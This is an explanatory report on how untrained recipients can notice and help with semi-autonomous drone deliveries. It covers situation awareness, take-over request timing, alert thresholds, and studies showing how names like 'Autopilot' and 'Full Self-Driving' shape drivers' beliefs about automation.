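# How non-expert users keep situation awareness and control when a semi-autonomous drone delivers to them

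## Drone deliveries, the people involved and the terms used to study them

A delivery drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a package from a shop or warehouse to a customer's home or an agreed spot such as a park. Software flies it for nearly the whole trip while a trained employee supervises remotely. Drone delivery is growing fast in the United States. According to Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026), Amazon plans to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of 2026, and Wing, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, expects to fly from more than 270 Walmart stores by 2027. Most of these flights end near someone with no drone training. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, want to know whether that person can follow what the drone is doing and help when its software can't handle a situation.

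In an imaginary delivery, a drone carrying cold medicine hovers over a back garden. Its cameras detect a low dark shape on the grass where the package should go. The software cannot tell whether it is a shadow, a coiled hose or a sleeping dog. The customer knows the family dog sleeps there every afternoon and could identify the shape at a glance, but is in the kitchen, on the phone, looking at a laptop.

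Amazon and Wing both build their drones to handle this situation without the customer's help. When the delivery spot is not clear, Amazon's drone looks for another one nearby. Wing's can abandon the delivery and fly home, or make a slow, controlled landing, according to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*. In experiments with untrained people, the system instead prompts a human for input.

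### The phases of a delivery

On a first order, Amazon has the customer confirm a delivery point in the front yard, backyard or driveway, which is then used for later orders. The customer knows things that an aerial survey may not show, such as where the children play, which gate stays open and which flat surface is a hot tub. Axios reports that an Amazon drone has dropped a package into a hot tub by mistake. The customer's knowledge also goes out of date, since a spot that was empty in March may have a paddling pool on it in July.

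The recipient can contribute little during the drone's approach. Wing's aircraft typically cruises at 150 feet (about 46 metres) along a planned route, at up to about 60 miles per hour, and the company has the weather and air traffic data. The only useful information the recipient may have is that the delivery spot has changed since the order, for example because a car has just parked there.

Local knowledge matters most during the hover. Wing's drone stops at about 25 feet (8 metres). Amazon's comes down to about 13 feet (4 metres) and checks for people, pets, vehicles and other obstacles. A drone from Zipline, another American company, stays near 300 feet (90 metres) and lowers a smaller tethered craft with its own sensors and thrusters. Before a flight, Amazon's planning software models fixed obstacles such as buildings and power lines, but Amazon acknowledges that it cannot guarantee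 a clear spot in a customer's yard. A resident can often say what an object is and whether it is likely to move.

The drone's hover height also affects whether anyone looks up. Axios cites US Federal Aviation Administration tests that measured delivery noise from 50 feet away at 79 decibels for Zipline, 84 for Wing and 88 for Amazon. A quieter drone annoys the neighbours less, but it is also harder for a busy recipient to notice when it arrives.

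The drone then lowers the package on a cable or drops it a short distance. An earlier check that the area was clear can be out of date within seconds if a dog wakes up or a child runs out. A person watching may see this before the software reacts, but may also be a hazard. For example, Flytrex, a smaller delivery company, asks customers not to touch the package until the drone has wound its hook and wire back in, because removing it early can cause problems for the drone (Peterson, *First Order Expectations*).

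When the drone leaves, the recipient can see whether the package arrived intact or the line has caught on something, but usually has little left to decide. Knowing that a dog is on the grass, for example, is useful from when the drone starts to hover until it releases the package.

### Recipient, bystander and remote pilot

The people around a delivery differ in what they know, what they see and what they can do. For *Challenges and Future Directions for Human-Drone Interaction Research*, Lingam, Franssen and colleagues (2024) interviewed eleven experts, most of them from drone research, aviation and human-computer interaction. The experts described an operator, a recipient and a bystander. In a commercial delivery, the operator is the remote pilot, the trained employee responsible for the flight.

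| Role | Knows | Sees | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | What is coming, roughly when, and how people use the garden | The drop-off spot, if they look | Keep people, pets and cars away; collect the package |
| Bystander | Often neither whose drone it is nor where it is going | The drone, and perhaps the spot | Move away, or come closer out of curiosity |
| Remote pilot | The flight plan, the weather, the air traffic and the procedures | A map-like display of flights | Respond when a flight needs attention |

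The trained staff who oversee a delivery remotely cannot see the garden. Wing wrote in 2022 that its pilots do not watch a live camera feed or use a joystick. Amazon says its flight monitors see lines and arrows on a map-like display, with no live video. Based on these descriptions, a remote pilot could not tell the dog from the hose either. The recipient may be the only person who can see the delivery spot, but is also the person who knows least about what the drone needs.

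Companies ask little of recipients beyond keeping the area clear. Wing's *What to expect when the drone arrives?* (2020) tells customers to keep people and pets back and says that otherwise "there's no need to do anything". Zipline also asks recipients to be at the delivery location at the selected time.

The experts whom Lingam and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether recipients should have more power than that. Some thought that limited control, such as a gesture sending the drone left or right, would help it land safely in crowded places and emergencies, where a distant operator struggles to grasp the scene. Others answered that a recipient who does not know how to take control would make a failure worse. One expert objected to one-way communication: "If a drone is shouting to you, but you cannot shout back". The eleven experts were describing what they expected, and nobody in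 the study tried the options out. However, an experiment can test both sides' claims about what untrained people can do.

Bystanders further complicate deliveries in public places. In a park, the drone may hover over several people when only one of them ordered something, and a message meant for the recipient may reach them all. They may then be unsure whom it is for, or as one of the experts put it, "Am I the recipient or is he the recipient?"

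### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means noticing what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley defined these three levels, and *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applies her definition to people supervising drones.

At level 1, perception, the customer in the kitchen looks up and sees a drone hovering and a dog on the grass. At level 2, comprehension, the customer understands that the drone is holding its position because of the dog and cannot lower the package there. At level 3, projection, the customer expects that the dog will jump at the cable if the drone lowers it, or that the drone will leave with the medicine if nobody moves the dog.

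People can reach one level of situation awareness without reaching the next. Hovering is usually a normal part of a delivery, so a customer who sees the drone hover may not realize that something is wrong. Designers need different remedies for customers who don't notice the drone and customers who don't understand what it is doing. A loud tone can make someone look up, but it doesn't show why the drone is waiting.

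### Automation, take-over requests and workload

The level of automation is the actual division of work between machine and person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates this work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can have a different level for each.

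In the garden, the drone can automatically acquire information with its cameras and carry out any decision with its motors, but its analysis has stopped because it cannot interpret the dark shape. The customer can do part of the analysis by saying whether the spot is clear, or make the decision by choosing whether the drone waits or flies home. Such a drone is semi-autonomous because it can do the task alone most of the time but needs a human decision in some situations.

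The announced autonomy level is what users hear or read about how much the drone does alone, whether in the company's label for it, a display or an instruction. It is separate from the drone's actual autonomy, since a company can call the same drone "fully autonomous" or "assisted" without changing its software. The announced level can change how closely people watch the drone. People who take no part in an automated process tend to lose track of it, which researchers call being out of the loop.

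A take-over request is a message that prompts a person to make a decision or assume control within a limited time. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, built one for untrained people watching videos of a simulated drone. The request lasted ten seconds and opened with a beep. In some versions, a voice then gave the reason, such as strong wind at high altitude, while the matching icons lit up on the screen. The person then had up to seven seconds to respond. The time budget, measured from the beep to the deadline, was therefore 17 seconds. A designer can also send a pre-alert, an early signal that a request may follow. For the customer in the kitchen, that might be a message a minute before arrival saying that the drone may need help with the delivery spot.

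Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity a task uses. The workload that matters for a recipient may come from things unrelated to the drone, such as the phone call and the laptop, which leave less attention for a message about the dog. An explanation that helps someone watching from the garden may be too long for someone in the middle of a conversation.

### How researchers measure awareness and workload

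The most direct test of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the display and asks about the scene, such as where the dog was, whether the delivery spot was usable and what the drone was about to do. The researcher then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation, so the participant's confidence does not affect the score. Xu and colleagues used the technique with six professional pilots supervising simulated fleets of up to 15 drones. The pilots kept their awareness with five to ten drones, but with more they shifted towards reacting to problems as they came up.

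SAGAT has three drawbacks. Researchers cannot freeze a real drone delivery to ask the questions. The answers depend on memory, so a participant who noticed a dog and then forgot it may answer wrongly. The questions also change what participants watch for, since someone who has been asked about pets will then look for them.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves once the task is over. In its common form there are ten items, each scored from 1 to 7. They cover the demand that the situation placed on attention (D), the supply of attention the person had available (S) and the person's understanding (U). The score is:

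SA = U − (D − S)

Self-ratings are easy to collect and work outside a simulator, but people cannot report what they never noticed. A customer who thought the delivery was going smoothly would rate demand low and understanding high, and would get a good score even if a dog were lying under the drone. The formula also mixes awareness with workload, so a difference in scores between two designs can be hard to interpret.

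The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare the six scales in pairs, making 15 comparisons. The number of times a person picks a scale becomes its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain mean. In both versions, people rate the task as a whole after it ends, so a delivery with ten quiet minutes and five frantic seconds can be scored as a light load, even though those five seconds may be the ones that matter.

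Decision accuracy and response time measure what people do. Gundappa and colleagues gave participants six buttons, such as "go up", "go left" and "land immediately", and counted an answer as correct if it was among the solutions the researchers had intended. Every scenario had at least one correct and one incorrect option. A random guess could therefore be correct between one time in six and five times in six, depending on the scenario, so a raw accuracy percentage means little without a comparison group.

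Accuracy can also understate awareness. In five of the 20 scenarios, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle in its path, and an icon showed that it could not land where it was. Many participants chose to land anyway. The researchers concluded that these participants had noticed the damage but reacted to it wrongly, and that perceiving information and deciding what to do about it are separate processes. Response time is just as ambiguous, because a fast answer may come from quick understanding or from a hasty guess. In this study, timing started only when the request ended, and participants were not told to hurry beyond meeting the deadline.

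Many drone studies measure trust or perceived safety instead of situation awareness. A customer who trusts the drone completely may for that reason never look up, while another may understand that a 78-pound aircraft is about to descend to 13 feet and be frightened. The experts interviewed by Lingam and colleagues said that a lack of awareness can create uncertainty, which can raise perceived risk, but they treated awareness and perceived risk as separate problems. Some recommended propeller guards, which might well make people feel safer but would not help them predict what the drone will do next.

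### Three influences and three kinds of control

A designer who wants the customer in the kitchen to help can adjust the announced autonomy level, which may affect whether the customer expects to be needed at all. The designer can also adjust the timing of proactive messages, which the system sends without being asked. The customer has no time to look if a message comes too late, and may forget it if it comes too early. The mental effort each message takes also matters, because the customer is doing something else.

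How much awareness is enough depends on what the person can actually do, and the word "control" covers powers that differ a great deal.

Stopping the drone requires the least from the recipient, who only has to recognise a danger, such as a child running under the cable, and press one button. This takes no knowledge of flight. But the system must then do something safe by itself, because a drone that stops halfway through a delivery is still in the air with a package on a line.

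Choosing among the drone's options requires more understanding. The recipient might choose between waiting, using the driveway and cancelling, and the software would carry out the choice. Gundappa and colleagues tested this kind of control, although some of their buttons named directions. Some participants tried to land where landing was impossible, which shows the risk of offering an option that the drone cannot carry out.

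Steering means continuously guiding the drone's movement, which requires projection from one moment to the next as well as skill with the controls. Pilots also have to align their own view with the direction the drone is facing, which Xu and colleagues describe as a difficulty for trained operators. For example, when the drone faces a recipient standing in the garden, its left is the recipient's right.

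## What theory predicts about automation, attention and interruption

### The out-of-the-loop argument

The theory of how people supervise machines predates delivery drones and grew out of work in chemical plants and cockpits. Much of it goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the work that remains for people harder.

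Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. If the system has worked well for a long time, the operator watches it even less. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

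The operator also gets worse at taking over. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may start to control the process like a novice, overshooting and correcting back and forth instead of bringing it smoothly to a new level. Knowledge of how the process behaves becomes harder to recall too.

Even a skilled operator needs a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge writes that operators in manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who responds to an alarm has to act without that preparation. The alarm probably also means that something unusual has happened, and handling it takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator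 to step in, may need the most operator training.

Good automation can also hide a problem while it develops, because the controls keep correcting for it. For example, a drone holding its position in a rising wind looks steady from the ground until its motors reach full power.

Endsley et al. tested part of this argument by having people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. After the system failed, low situation awareness went together with slow decisions. The researchers thought the most likely reason for the low awareness was that people had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

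One form of the problem is complacency, which the US Aviation Safety Reporting System defines as self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant because of "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (cited in MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, 2021). Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum": the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less situation awareness its operators have and the less likely they are to be able to take over. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI, and adds that people have trouble seeing AI's limits. A customer, for instance, has no way of knowing which shapes on a lawn a drone's image recognition tends to misidentify.

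### How a customer differs from an operator

Bainbridge described an operator who is trained, works shifts and supervises the process as a job. In drone delivery, the remote pilot fits this description. The recipient has no training, shift or supervisory job, so only part of Bainbridge's argument applies to them.

Some of the theory doesn't apply to delivery customers. They have no flying skill to lose, and first-time customers can't, strictly speaking, fall out of the control loop because they have never been in it. The drone is near the house for only a minute or two, so nobody has to stay vigilant for half an hour.

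Building a picture of the situation is harder for the customer than for a plant operator. An operator who has lost track still knows what normal running looks like. Bainbridge asks whether an unskilled person can monitor a system, and points out that whoever monitors it has to know what correct behaviour is, which takes special training or displays. A customer who has seen two deliveries doesn't know whether a 20-second hover is normal. But the customer already knows the garden and the dog, which pilot training wouldn't teach.

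People become complacent about automation only after it has repeatedly worked well for them. Someone who has received fifty packages without trouble has good reason to stop watching the drone, but a first-time customer can only go by what the company says about it. The announced autonomy level should therefore matter most to people with little experience.

Bainbridge advises that a system should shut a process down automatically when this is simple and has little downside, which would often leave the customer out. Bainbridge's example of a process that can't simply shut down is an aircraft in the air, but a delivery drone is an easier case because it can hover for a while or fly home. Doing so uses some battery charge and leaves the package undelivered. A customer's help is worth having only if it leads to a better result than hovering or flying home.

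### Why a spoken message competes with a conversation

The customer in the kitchen is on the phone and looking at a laptop. Whether a message about the dog gets through depends partly on how it arrives. An older view of attention treated mental effort as a single pool that all tasks draw on. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, divides it into several pools along four dimensions:

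- **Stage:** perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- **Code:** words use different resources from spatial information.
- **Modality:** hearing uses different resources from seeing.
- **Visual channel:** focal vision, which people use to read and recognise things, differs from ambient vision, which picks up movement and orientation across the whole visual field.

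Two tasks interfere more when they need the same resources. In a simple version of the model, each task gets a demand score of 0 (automatic), 1 (easy) or 2 (difficult). The total, which ranges from 0 to 8, is the sum of the two scores and the number of dimensions on which the tasks conflict.

The table applies the conflict part of this scheme to three ways of telling the customer about the dark shape on the grass.

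| Message | Conflict with a phone conversation | Conflict with reading a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence | 3 (stage, code, modality) | 2 (stage, code) |
| Written sentence | 2 (stage, code) | 4 (all four) |
| Photo of the garden with the shape circled | 1 (stage) | 3 (stage, modality, visual channel) |

So speech is the worst choice for someone in a conversation and the best of the three for someone reading. Looking out at the garden interferes with a conversation about as little as looking at the photo does. Our customer is talking and reading at once, so every channel conflicts with something they are doing.

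Wickens reports that the model accounted for 98% of the variance in how much a second task disrupted drivers' responses to hazards in a simulator. It predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected that task at the expense of the others. A customer on an important work call may likewise protect the call and ignore the message.

Designers can use the model to rank designs, but not to judge whether any of them is good enough. It also matters mainly when people are overloaded, so the format of a message should make little difference to someone standing idle in the garden. And people don't always divide their attention sensibly. Sounds especially can pull it away from a more important task. A short tone is therefore good at getting a customer to look up, but potentially dangerous if the customer is holding a pan of hot oil. A designer could use a tone to get attention and a photo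 to explain the problem, with almost no speech.

### Four ways to interrupt someone

A message also has to arrive at some particular moment. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, distinguishes four ways of settling when, and illustrates them with a person supervising an uncrewed aircraft. For a delivery they would look like this:

- **Immediate:** the question takes over the customer's phone screen as soon as the drone needs an answer.
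- **Negotiated:** the phone buzzes and shows that a question is waiting, and the customer chooses when to open it, or whether to.
- **Mediated:** other software decides when to pass the question on, for example by waiting until a call ends.
- **Scheduled:** questions come only at an agreed time, such as one minute before arrival.

In McFarlane's experiment with 36 people, negotiation, which let people choose when to deal with an interruption, was the best method overall. Immediate interruption was better when small delays mattered, and people who could choose sometimes waited too long.

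Mediation has a similar weakness, and a standard fix is "bounded deferral", which *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) traces to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and colleagues. The system holds a message while the user is busy but delivers it once a maximum delay has passed. This suits email, where the maximum might be several minutes, but there may be no time to defer a message during a drone's final descent.

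A company could also use the methods in sequence. It could tell customers when they order that a question may come shortly before arrival (scheduled), send a pre-alert that they can open when convenient (negotiated), and interrupt immediately only if the drone then gets stuck. Each step lets customers prepare for the next.

### A worked time budget

Suppose a drone sends an alert as it starts to descend from 30 metres at 2 metres per second. It reaches the ground in 30 ÷ 2 = 15 seconds. In that time the customer has to notice the alert, understand the message, find the drone and the delivery spot, decide what to do and do it. All the figures in this example are invented.

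| Step | Smart speaker in the kitchen | Phone in a pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 2 s | 4 s |
| Take in the message | 5 s | 9 s |
| Find the drone and the spot | 4 s | 6 s |
| Decide | 2 s | 2 s |
| Act | 1 s | 1 s |
| **Total** | **14 s** | **22 s** |
| **Time left out of 15 s** | **1 s** | **7 s too late** |

The phone takes longer because the customer feels a buzz, spends 5 seconds getting the phone out and unlocking it, and reads for 4 seconds before going to the window.

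Even the kitchen figures are optimistic. If they are averages, many people will need more than 15 seconds. An order to stop also won't help once the drone has nearly reached the dog. If the order has to arrive by the time the drone is 4 metres up, customers have only 26 ÷ 2 = 13 seconds, and the one in the kitchen is too late as well.

The simplest remedy is for the drone to hover while it waits. Ten seconds of hovering gives the customer with the phone 3 seconds to spare before touchdown, but uses some extra battery and makes more noise. Sending the same alert earlier may not work, because the cameras may not pick out the shape from higher up.

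A pre-alert avoids this because it doesn't have to describe the problem. It only has to get the customer to take out the phone and stand by the window. When the question comes, the customer might need 1 second to notice it, 4 to read it, 1 to find the spot, 2 to decide and 1 to act. That total of 9 seconds leaves 6 seconds of the descent to spare. If the pre-alert comes too early, though, the customer may have put the phone away again.

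Gundappa and colleagues allowed participants 17 seconds, and because they were already watching a screen, they needed little time to notice what was happening and didn't have to walk to a window. Someone in a kitchen would have to do both, which would leave less of the 17 seconds to respond.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

Some alerts aren't worth sending even when there is time to respond. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed a rule for email: alert the user when the expected value of the alert outweighs the expected disruption. The disruption depends on what the user is probably doing, such as writing or sitting in a meeting. The value is what the user gains by learning the news now instead of the next time they would have checked. An alert about a drone is therefore worth less to someone who is already watching it.

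The email rule assumes that users do the ideal thing once they have the information. That is too generous for an untrained person with 15 seconds. For a delivery, the rule needs to include the chance that the customer acts correctly:

p × (q × B − w × H) > C

Here p is the probability that the delivery needs help. When it does, the customer responds correctly and in time with probability q, and harmfully with probability w. B is the benefit of a correct response compared with what the drone would have done alone, H is the harm done by a wrong response, and C is the burden of the interruption, which the customer bears whether or not the delivery needed help.

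Suppose a correct response saves 10 dollars by avoiding a second flight, a wrong one does 20 dollars of damage, and an interruption costs the customer the equivalent of 50 cents. If 60% of customers would respond correctly, 10% wrongly and the rest not at all, an alert about real trouble is worth an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 4 dollars before subtracting the cost of the interruption. The alert is worth sending when p, the probability that the trouble is real, is above 0.50 ÷ 4, or 12.5%.

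The probability of trouble at which the drone should alert the customer depends heavily on how likely customers are to respond correctly in time. If their phones are in their pockets and only 30% do so, an alert about real trouble is worth 1 dollar and the threshold rises to 50%. At 20%, the alert is worth nothing, and the drone should not send it however likely trouble is. Giving customers more time, clearer messages and safer answer options therefore makes it worth asking them in more situations.

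Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes similar thresholds for LookOut, an experimental assistant that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut did nothing when it estimated a low likelihood that the user wanted help, asked when the likelihood was higher, and acted when it was higher still. The threshold for acting rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted action is then more harmful, and falls when the user is rushed and would lose more by going without help.

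An alert from a delivery drone can save the company a second flight, but it interrupts the customer, who may be on a phone call. A company that considered only its own benefit would send too many alerts.

### Why most alerts may be false

The probability p can be low even when the detector is good. Suppose 1 in 500 deliveries has a problem that needs the customer's help. The software detects 95% of these cases, but also sends an alert in 2% of the deliveries that would have gone fine without it.

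In 10,000 deliveries, 20 run into trouble and 19 of those produce an alert. The other 9,980 produce about 200 false alarms. So 19 of about 219 alerts are real, or roughly 9%. That is below the 12.5% threshold in the example above, so on these numbers the company shouldn't send the alerts.

Even if the software caught all 20 cases, only about 9% of alerts would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to nearly half. But a less sensitive detector usually misses more real trouble, so the company has to decide whether false alarms or missed problems are worse.

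Frequent false alarms also lead operators to stop trusting the system. In this example, a customer who ignored every alert would be right more than nine times out of ten. As more people ignore alerts, q falls and the threshold for sending one rises.

However, an individual customer has few chances to learn this. Someone who orders once a week would get an alert about once a year and a real one about once a decade. The chance that the first three alerts are all false is about 76%. First-time customers may well take an alert seriously, and regular customers would be slow to develop the habit of ignoring alerts.

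Whether an alert counts as a false alarm depends on what the drone would otherwise do. If the drone reports an obstacle and the dark shape is only a shadow, the report is wrong, but the alert is still useful if the drone was about to fly home with the medicine, because the customer can correct the mistake and save the delivery. The company can raise the share of useful alerts by sending them only when the software has looked again, failed to find another delivery spot and is about to abandon the delivery.

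### Predictions for the three influences

Suppose two groups see a drone behave identically, but one group hears an announcement that it is fully autonomous and the other that it may need help. The out-of-the-loop argument predicts that the first group will look at the drone less, answer questions about the scene less accurately and respond more slowly to the first take-over request. The gap should narrow after that request, because both groups then know that the drone may need their help. The prediction fails if the groups differ only in how much they trust the drone.

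The time budget predicts that proactive messages work best when they come neither too late nor too early. Correct responses should rise steeply as the warning gets longer, until most people have time for every step. More time should then add little, and a very early warning should do worse because people forget it or the scene changes. The best warning should be longer for people with a phone in a pocket than for people already looking at a screen. Finding that earlier warnings are always better would count against this prediction.

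Multiple resource theory predicts that the message format requiring the least mental effort depends on what the person is doing. Spoken messages should take more effort than pictures during a conversation and less during reading, with little difference for people who are doing nothing else. If one format takes the least effort in every condition, the theory is of little help in designing these messages.

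The theories differ on how involved the customer should be. The out-of-the-loop argument is a reason to give people something to do. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and improve their awareness. But every extra task uses mental capacity, and a busy person may have none to spare. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

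Existing workload may explain part of the conflict. In another study that Bainbridge describes, people did better with manual control when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. By analogy, asking a recipient to confirm that the delivery spot is clear might help one who is waiting in the garden but overwhelm one who is on a phone call.

The two theories' predictions differ most for a customer who is on the phone and hears that the drone may need help. The out-of-the-loop argument predicts that the customer will become more aware of the drone. Resource theory predicts that the customer will either become more aware of the drone but handle the call less well, or keep attending to the call and become no more aware of it. An experiment can distinguish these outcomes only if it measures performance on both tasks.

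## Experiments on telling people how autonomous a system is

According to the out-of-the-loop argument, people will watch a drone less if a company tells them it is fully autonomous. To test this, researchers have to keep the drone the same and change only what they tell people. If the actual level of automation also changes, so does people's task, and that could explain any difference in their awareness.

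Most of the evidence comes from cars. Several carmakers sell systems that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on some roads while the driver keeps watching and stays ready to take over. The industry's standard scale classes these systems as Level 2, or partial automation. All Level 2 systems require the driver to pay attention, but their names range from "Driving Assistant Plus" to "Full Self-Driving".

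### What people infer from a name

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five system names, picked at random, and didn't mention the carmaker. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports that drivers were more likely to think each behaviour in the survey was safe when the system was called "Autopilot", Tesla's name, than when it had any of the other names. Answers differed less among the other four names.

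InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* reports that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 27% for Cadillac's Super Cruise. Yet Super Cruise is designed for hands-free driving on some roads.

Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot. Another problem with the comparison is that Autopilot was already famous, so some of the drivers may have based their answers on news stories and advertising rather than on the word itself.

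In a newer survey for the UK Department for Transport, *What Does It Mean?*, Moss, Behailu and Jordan (2026) asked 2,186 people how much attention a driver needs to pay when each of five systems is on. The correct answer was full attention every time. The survey included people who said they didn't know, but the last column of the table leaves them out.

| Name | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Wrong, among those who gave an answer |
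|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 33% | 44% | 23% | 57% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 36% | 44% | 21% | 55% |
| Autopilot | 35% | 42% | 23% | 55% |
| SuperCruise | 34% | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| BlueCruise | 27% | 26% | 47% | 49% |

People gave the fewest wrong answers about BlueCruise, Ford's system, but also the fewest right ones. Among people who gave an answer, the gap between it and Full Self-Driving shrinks from 18 percentage points to 8. A vague name seems to leave many people with no belief at all. A delivery company that stopped calling its drones autonomous would still have to tell customers whether a drone might need their help.

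Adding "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving" made participants' wrong answers less extreme but did not reduce their number. The share of participants who thought the driver needed to pay no attention fell from 12% to 4%, and the share who thought drivers could take their hands off the wheel fell from 32% to 22%. Most of the change was towards believing that some attention was enough.

People who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars were wrong about Autopilot most often, at 62%, compared with 20% of those who had never heard of such cars. People who had driven with some kind of driver assistance were also wrong more often than people who had not (50% versus 34%). This weakens Tesla's objection a little, although few of these people can have been Tesla owners.

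Law professor Smith (2025) argues in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* that developers, including Tesla, and regulators agree that "self-driving" correctly describes only a system whose user doesn't need to pay attention. On that reading, people who took "Full Self-Driving" literally understood the term but overestimated what the car could do.

### The same car under two names

Surveys record what people believe about a system's name, but the participants don't drive. For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) recruited 90 people who had never driven a Level 2 car. They all drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, its logos covered, for about 31 miles on a freeway near Washington, DC. One group learned that the system was called DriveAssist and the other that it was called AutonoDrive.

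Both groups received the same accurate safety information, but with different emphasis. The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and showed a driver with her hands in her lap, near the wheel. The AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do, and showed her smiling with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until the part about limitations, which he read quickly and in a flat voice. Because the name, emphasis, images and narration all varied together, it is unknown how much of the effect came from the name.

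After training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at any time. But the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. The system probably could not have handled most of these. Even after the drive, only 44% of the AutonoDrive group knew that the system didn't respond to cars alongside, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group.

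On the road, AutonoDrive drivers had both hands off the wheel 88% of the time and their feet off the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 77% and 54% for DriveAssist drivers.

Near the end of the outward leg, the system gave control back to the driver without advance notice. A light on the steering wheel flashed red and the car beeped. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to grasp the wheel, but 15 of them took more than 4 seconds and the slowest took 12. The researchers had chosen 4 seconds as the limit for an appropriate response, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they exceeded it. More AutonoDrive drivers took over 5 seconds (23% against 6% in the other group), but the sample was small and the difference amounts to only about six people.

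This part of the experiment was a weak test. A researcher sat in the passenger seat and often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut the longest times short. Some drivers may also have waited because they expected the researcher to speak up if anything was wrong.

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) found a clearer effect in a simulator study in Germany, which Singer and Jenness summarise. They gave people introductory material that either raised or lowered their trust in an automated car. People in the high-trust group looked away from the road more. When the car handed over control in a dangerous situation, they responded more slowly and were more likely to crash.

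These two experiments partly support the out-of-the-loop prediction. What people hear beforehand can change how ready they are to take over, and in the simulator it also changed how much they watched. But neither experiment tested whether people could describe the scene around them. On the freeway, drivers' hand and foot positions showed confidence in the car, which isn't the same as awareness. The Cadillac's camera also set off alerts when drivers looked away for several seconds, so the two groups may have watched the road about equally.

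The kind of training mattered too. People who had ridden along while a researcher demonstrated the system kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read a booklet and 49% for those who watched a video. They were also the least likely to respond to the handover within 4 seconds. Watching a neighbour's delivery go perfectly might likewise make customers less ready to respond if their own has a problem.

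### What experience corrects

After the drive, the AutonoDrive and DriveAssist groups differed on only three of the eight collision situations. The gap had narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident, while the AutonoDrive drivers had not become less confident. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve if its set speed was too high rose from 27% before the drive to 62% after it. The drive had given them few chances to find out what the system couldn't do.

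Beggiato and Krems (2013), also summarised by Singer and Jenness, had a different result. They gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. One description was accurate, one left out possible problems and one added problems that didn't exist. Over three simulator drives in six weeks, all three groups' beliefs about the system became more accurate. Trust fell only in the group whose description had left out possible problems, and that group ended up trusting the system least.

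A later study on real roads may explain the difference. Beggiato and colleagues had 15 people make ten trips with adaptive cruise control and found that drivers tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never encountered on the road.

Drone customers would probably forget in the same way, because most deliveries go smoothly. If the company tells them at sign-up that the drone may need help, few will remember it 30 deliveries later. The company would have to remind them shortly before the drone arrives.

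In interviews for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), many Tesla drivers described growing more comfortable with repeated use and spending less mental effort on driving. One said "It drives better than a human", except when someone else does something silly. Another felt nervous when switching back to manual driving. The interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show how much of this trust came from Tesla's name for the system.

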